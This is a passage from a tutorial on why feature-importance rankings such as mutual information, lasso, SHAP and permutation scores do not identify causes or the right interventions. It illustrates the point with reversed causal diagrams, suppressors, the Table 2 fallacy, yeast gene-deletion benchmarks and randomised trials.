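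Grouping correlated features before merging the rankings fixes the first example, because $X_3$ and its copy become one entry and the original order returns. It does not help with the second, where a correlation threshold of 0.7 puts all five features in a single group, leaving nothing to rank. Dropping one feature at a time and refitting does separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. The squared error rises by 0.044 when either relevant feature is dropped and does not rise when an irrelevant one is. That difference is easy to detect with 1,000 rows, but with 100 it would barely stand out from the noise.

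## What a ranking can and cannot say about causes and actions

Dropping a feature and refitting the model exposes a proxy only if the dataset contains the variable that the proxy stands in for. Suppose nobody measured $X_1$ in the running example. The proxy $X_2$ then beats $X_3$ on every score:

| Score | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.183 | 0.139 |
| Tree formula (nats) | 0.221 | 0.177 |
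| Lasso coefficient at penalty 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Permutation importance, best model | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| Rise in error when dropped | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Effect on $Y$ of raising the feature by 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The scores are all correct, because without $X_1$, $X_2$ is the better predictor, both on its own and alongside $X_3$. Every method would rank it first, and so would the consensus, but someone who then spent money on raising $X_2$ would gain nothing.

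The usual reliability tests would not detect this. More rows make the order of $X_2$ and $X_3$ more stable, $X_2$ easily outranks shuffled features and its own knockoff, and a model that uses $X_2$ predicts new cases well. All the methods use data with the same column missing, so their agreement cannot correct for the omission. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make the general point in *Null importance* that an importance result can be stable without measuring what the analyst wants to know.

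### Same data, different causes

Measuring $X_1$ exposes $X_2$ as redundant, but it still does not settle what $X_2$ does. A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while the other variables in the diagram stay fixed. This is the diagram of the running example, without the noise feature:

$$X_2\leftarrow X_1\rightarrow Y\leftarrow X_3 .$$

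Now reverse the arrow between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Let $X_2$ be a standard normal variable that causes $X_1$, with $X_1=0.9\,X_2+\sqrt{0.19}\,V$ and $V$ an independent standard normal variable, and keep the equation for $Y$:

$$X_2\rightarrow X_1\rightarrow Y\leftarrow X_3 .$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ still have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so the data have the same distribution as before. Every importance score is therefore the same under both diagrams. But raising $X_2$ by 1 now raises $Y$ by 0.9, because it raises $X_1$, whereas in the original example raising $X_2$ had no effect on $Y$.

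So no score computed from these data can determine the intervention effect of $X_2$, however many rows there are. The analyst needs outside knowledge, such as that $X_1$ comes first in time. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, stress that causal conclusions always need additional assumptions of this kind.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *FADO* that causal direction can be worked out from data if relations are linear, the noise terms are independent and not Gaussian, and no common causes are missing. FADO is a neural network that estimates the intervention effect of every feature from a table of observations. The team trained it on simulated datasets with known effects. If several diagrams fit the data equally well, the best such a network can do is average their effects, weighted by how common each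 diagram was in training. If the two diagrams above were equally common, its best estimate for $X_2$ would be 0.45, which is wrong under both.

### Effects, intermediate steps and suppressors

A missing common cause is only one reason a feature's score may not match the effect of intervening on it. The table gives exact values for four variants of the running example. The coefficients are from ordinary least squares with unlimited data and all the measured features included.

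| Diagram | Feature | Mutual information with $Y$ | Coefficient | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2\leftarrow X_1\rightarrow Y$, $X_1$ not measured | $X_2$ | 0.183 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $X_2\rightarrow X_1\rightarrow Y$ | $X_2$ | 0.183 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $Y\rightarrow S$ | $S$ | 0.646 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $Y\rightarrow S\leftarrow N$ | $N$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The second row is for the reversed diagram, where all of the influence of $X_2$ passes through $X_1$. Once a model contains $X_1$, adding $X_2$ does not improve its predictions, so lasso gives $X_2$ a coefficient of zero. An analyst who discards every feature with a zero coefficient would discard a cause that is nearly as strong as $X_1$ and possibly easier to change.

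In the third row, $S$ is a consequence of the target, such as a symptom of a disease, and equals $Y$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Its mutual information is far above the 0.238 nats of $X_1$, so it ranks first. Including it also halves the coefficients of the real causes, to 0.5 for $X_1$ and 0.4 for $X_3$. But treating the symptom does not affect the disease. Such features are easy to include by accident. When Flaxman and colleagues ran a standard SHAP analysis on data from a real randomised marketing trial, it highlighted a feature that leaked the outcome.

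The fourth row adds a measurement of the noise in $S$. For example, $S$ could be an instrument reading of $Y$ and $N$ the instrument's drift, so that $S=Y+N$. The drift is unrelated to $Y$, but subtracting it from the reading gives $Y$ exactly, so the best model is $S-N$. $N$ gets a coefficient of −1 and a permutation importance of 2, while $X_1$ and $X_3$, the only features that influence $Y$, both get zero.

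A feature like $N$, which improves predictions without being related to the target, is a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can use age to judge whether a reading is high for that person. Age then looks important, although it is unrelated to the disease. The paper lists several popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including permutation importance and SHAP.

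Haufe and colleagues want importance scores to be nonzero only for features statistically associated with the target. In theory, mutual information meets this requirement, so it gives suppressors a score of zero. But the requirement also means a score of zero for both coins in the two-coin example, even though turning over either coin always changes the target. It still allows nonzero scores for proxies and symptoms, because they are associated with the target.

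$S$ in the fourth row is a common effect of $Y$ and $N$. $Y$ and $N$ are unrelated overall but become related once $S$ is known, because a high reading with little drift must come from a high $Y$. An analyst can cause the same problem by choosing which cases enter the data, even if the common effect is not in the model. The colorectal cancer study, for example, included only patients with a positive stool test. Cancer and haemorrhoids can both cause a positive test, so among people who test positive, those with haemorrhoids will have cancer less often, even if haemorrhoids do not affect cancer. This association is useful for spotting false positives but is no basis for advice on prevention.

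### The Table 2 fallacy

The second table in a medical paper often lists the coefficient of every variable in one regression model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading all these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking can affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the model has to include them. Age can also affect smoking. If the diagram contains everything relevant, the three coefficients mean different things:

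- The coefficient of HIV is its total effect on the log-odds of stroke.
- The coefficient of smoking leaves out whatever smoking does by raising the risk of HIV infection.
- The coefficient of age leaves out whatever age does through smoking and through HIV.

If an unmeasured variable $U$ affects both smoking and stroke, the coefficient of HIV remains correct, because $U$ is linked to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The coefficient of smoking is biased, because smoking is also a proxy for $U$. The coefficient of age is biased too, because smoking is a common effect of age and $U$, and holding it fixed creates an association between them.

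An extreme version with made-up numbers shows how large the bias can be. Suppose smoking equals age plus $U$, and stroke risk equals $U$, so neither smoking nor age affects stroke. Stroke risk then equals smoking minus age, so the regression gives smoking a coefficient of 1 and age a coefficient of −1, and ageing would seem to protect against stroke.

Ranking variables by coefficient size makes the fallacy worse, because it puts total effects, partial effects and biased estimates on a single scale. Including more variables does not necessarily help. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, point out that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable, even though a variable that should be held fixed for one question should be left free for another. For example, if drinking leads some people to smoke, a model that includes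 smoking leaves out the part of alcohol's effect on mortality that comes through smoking.

The fallacy is still common. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, raised it about a study of risk factors for death from COVID-19. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo advise authors to write that a variable "was associated with" the outcome in the adjusted model, and to avoid terms such as "protective factor". This advice is sensible but hard to follow in a ranking of "key drivers", because the format suggests that the top item is the one to change.

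### What a ranking does justify

The claim that the top features predict the target requires the weakest assumptions. It still has to be tested on rows not used in the ranking, and new cases have to arise in the same way as the old ones. This may no longer be true once people act on the ranking. In the original example, $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.55 with $Y$. If a clinic begins setting $X_2$ by treatment, regardless of $X_1$, the correlation falls to zero and $X_2$ is no longer useful even as a predictor.

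Conditional shuffling and drop-and-refit measure conditional association correctly only if the models behind them are good enough. The association also depends on which features are in the dataset. For example, $X_2$ is redundant when $X_1$ is included, but without $X_1$ it adds more than $X_3$ does.

The Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the target. It is the closest that conditional association comes to a causal reading. If no common causes are missing, and under some technical conditions, the blanket consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the running example it contains $X_1$ and $X_3$, and it would also contain the symptom $S$ if $S were added to the data.

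The analyst can narrow this down by using only features recorded before the target could have influenced them. The blanket then cannot contain effects of the target, so only direct causes remain, provided that no common cause is missing. The data cannot confirm that assumption, and it is often implausible. Even when it holds, a feature outside the blanket may be an indirect cause, like $X_2$ in the reversed diagram.

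The remaining use of a ranking is to shortlist features for experiments. The analyst then only has to claim that features near the top are more likely to have an effect than features picked at random, and experiments can test this claim directly.

### Rankings tested against interventions

In the best-known check, Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues used measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures and in 234 strains that each lacked one gene (*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, 2010). The deletion strains showed how removing each of the 234 genes changed the activity of all the others, about 1.25 million effects in total. The team tried to predict the strongest tenth of these effects from the 63 ordinary cultures alone.

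They compared lasso and elastic net with their own method, IDA, which makes explicit causal assumptions. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) describes IDA, which first uses conditional independencies in the data to find all the causal diagrams that fit. For each diagram, it estimates a feature's effect with a regression that holds only that feature's direct causes fixed. The result is a set of possible effects. In the running example, IDA would give 1 for $X_1$ under every diagram, and both 0 and 0.9 for $X_2$, because the data cannot show which of the two is correct.

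The same paper tested the methods on simulated gene networks from a public competition. The table shows how many of each method's top predictions were among the strongest tenth of effects. The second column combines the top ten predictions from each of five ten-gene networks.

| Method | Yeast, out of 50 | Simulated networks, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | 33 | 16 |
| Lasso | 10 | 5 |
| Elastic net | 8 | 6 |
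| Expected from random guessing | 5 | 5 |

In yeast, lasso found twice as many strong effects as random guessing would, but 40 of its top 50 predictions were misses. In the small simulated networks, lasso did no better than chance, and IDA had its largest advantage. In the other simulated settings, IDA was at least as good as lasso and elastic net.

One reason for the poor result is that a regression coefficient describes what happens when one gene changes and the others stay the same. Lecture slides from ETH Zürich, where the team worked, note that deleting a gene also changes other genes, which can't be held fixed. Reading the coefficients as the effects of deleting genes is therefore another case of the Table 2 fallacy, here with thousands of variables.

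Causal methods did less well in later work on real data. *CausalBench* (2022) compared methods for inferring gene networks on single-cell data with more than 400,000 interventional samples. Methods based on causal theory did not outperform the others, and methods that used the intervention data did no better than methods that ignored it. IDA's own developers also ran the yeast test in which it succeeded. The case for replacing importance rankings with an off-the-shelf causal method is therefore weaker than the yeast result suggests, although this does not make the rankings any better.

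A practical compromise is to use lasso only as a first screen. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) did this on a larger yeast dataset with 1,479 deletion strains, because running its causal method on all the genes would have taken too long. The screen only has to keep each target gene's direct causes, which is much easier than ranking them correctly. The paper still calls the problem very challenging, mainly because there are so many genes and some common causes are hidden.

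Simulations from 2026 suggest that simple scores carry some causal information. Flaxman and colleagues generated 200 random causal systems of each of eleven types and compared every feature's plain correlation with the target to its true intervention effect. The correlation between the two was 0.60 to 0.68 for ten of the types and 0.86 for the other. That seems high enough for making a shortlist, but far too low for choosing a single feature to act on. FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 with the true effects and did worst in systems with hidden common causes. The test favoured FADO, which had trained on systems of the same eleven types.

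*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also compared feature rankings with known causal effects. Only the methods that used causal information moved credit towards features at the start of a causal chain. Methods without that information credited features nearer the target, as lasso does in the reversed diagram.

### A simulator that could have answered the question

In *MarkerScout*, Moore, Agayie-Ntim and colleagues (2026) had an unusual opportunity to test a consensus ranking, because the interactions behind their data were known. The data were simulated patients with COVID-19, influenza or malaria, generated by a model of the immune system built from 1,450 explicit interactions (Moore, Mayo and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive mechanistic multicellular model of the human immune system*). One rule, for example, activates a type of white blood cell when either of two signalling proteins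 is present. *MarkerScout* combined five selection methods, including mutual information and L1-regularised logistic regression, with five classifiers, and merged the results of the 25 combinations in two ways, one of them robust rank aggregation.

The causes of an outcome are known in such a simulator. The team could have disabled each top-ranked component, rerun the same simulated patients and checked whether their outcomes changed. They could also have checked the model's rules to see which components influence the outcome. MarkerScout does not report either test.

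These tests matter more because of how the target is defined. A simulated patient was labelled as failing to clear the infection if the Immunoscore, a score computed by the simulator, passed a cut-off. A feature can predict this label because it drives the score, results from the same processes or is used to calculate it, and the ranking does not show which.

Moore and colleagues tested their features on real patients, but only for prediction. The top features predicted outcomes better than 94.4 percent of random feature sets of the same size for COVID-19, 66.7 percent for influenza and 60.7 percent for malaria. The COVID-19 result has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the paper later describes it as significant. The influenza and malaria results are well within the range expected by chance.

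The signalling protein IL-18 is one of the strongest COVID-19 markers, but someone looking for a treatment target could not tell from the ranking whether to raise it, lower it or leave it alone. It was higher in simulated patients who cleared the infection, whereas clinical data show that it is generally raised in severe cases. The paper acknowledges this conflict.

*CAMO* (2026), a method for finding causes in simulations populated by language-model agents, includes a protocol that would have suited this study. The researchers fix a pool of twelve interventions before looking at any ranking. Each intervention changes one mechanism, and many are placebos that should have little or no effect. They run every intervention with several random seeds and record which ones change the outcome significantly. A good ranking should put the effective interventions ahead of the placebos. Even a pool this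 small makes a demanding test, because if three of the twelve work, a random order would put all three at the top only once in 220 attempts on average.

### Causes that are not worth acting on

Even a perfect ranking of true causes would not be a list of actions to take, because some causes cannot be changed and others cannot be changed alone. A patient's age is fixed, for example, though it may help in deciding whom to treat first. The nanoparticle study ranked the shares of several lipids separately, but the shares in a particle add up to 100 percent, so increasing one means reducing another.

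Cost can also reverse the order. The benefit of acting on a feature is roughly

$$\text{effect per unit}\times\text{achievable change}-\text{cost}.$$

In the running example, $X_1$ has a larger effect per unit than $X_3$, 1 against 0.8. But if the same money can raise $X_1$ by 0.2 or $X_3$ by 1, the gains are 0.2 and 0.8, so $X_3$ is the better choice.

A cause may already be at its best level on average. Suppose that crop yield falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount of water, and that farms are spread evenly on both sides of the ideal. Water then has high mutual information with yield, but giving every farm more water would lower the average yield because the average farm already uses the right amount. Some farms need more water and others need less, and an importance score does not give the direction of the change.

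A powerful cause can also get a low score because it hardly varied in the data. If $X_3$ varied only a tenth as much, its mutual information would drop from 0.139 to 0.0016 nats, making it hard to tell apart from the noise features, even though its effect per unit would still be 0.8. Importance scores reflect the variation in the data, but decisions are often about changes that nobody has tried yet.

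Whether a feature is a good target for action also depends on whose outcome the action is meant to change. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which changes would get it accepted. Haufe and colleagues warn that those changes may not make the applicant more likely to repay. Changing a feature can therefore help an applicant get a loan without helping the bank reduce defaults.

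### What a decision needs instead

A decision about one feature requires an estimate of that feature's effect, from an analysis designed to estimate it. The analyst states what would change and by how much, draws a diagram of what else affects the feature and the target, and uses the diagram to choose which variables to hold fixed. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on using regression for prognosis and for intervention, explains that estimating the effect of a different feature generally requires a different model, so an analyst with five promising features should expect to build five models.

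The estimated effect of $X_2$ depends on which of the two diagrams the analyst assumes. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the analyst has to hold $X_1$ fixed, and the estimate is 0. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, the analyst has to leave $X_1$ out of the regression, and the estimate is 0.9. The software will run either regression without an error, so publishing the diagram next to the estimate at least lets readers see which assumption produced the number.

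Parts of a causal diagram can be tested, because it implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are known. For the parts that cannot, *Reflection on modern methods* suggests sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much bias an unmeasured common cause could produce. This would be especially useful for a feature at the top of a consensus ranking. If a fairly weak hidden common cause could explain the whole estimated effect, agreement among mutual information, trees and lasso is no reason to trust the estimate.

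A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because it assigns the feature's values at random. Suppose the experimenter sets $X_2$ to 1 in one group and to −1 in the other. The groups should have the same average $Y$ if $X_1$ causes $X_2$, but their averages should differ by 1.8 if $X_2$ causes $X_1$. Even a million rows of observational data on the same variables could not distinguish the two diagrams, whereas a trial with ten cases in each group would detect that difference about 80 percent of the time.

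Researchers can rarely afford to test hundreds of candidates, so a ranking still helps them decide what to test next. *The CausalBench challenge* (2023) describes a method called BetterBoost that updates a ranking as experimental results come in. It starts from scores for how well one gene predicts another. Where researchers have already perturbed the first gene, it tests whether the second changed and ranks the link by its p-value. It gives every untested link a p-value of 0.05 and orders these links by their predictive scores. Links supported by an experiment therefore rank first, untested links next, and links that failed their test last, even if their predictive scores are high.
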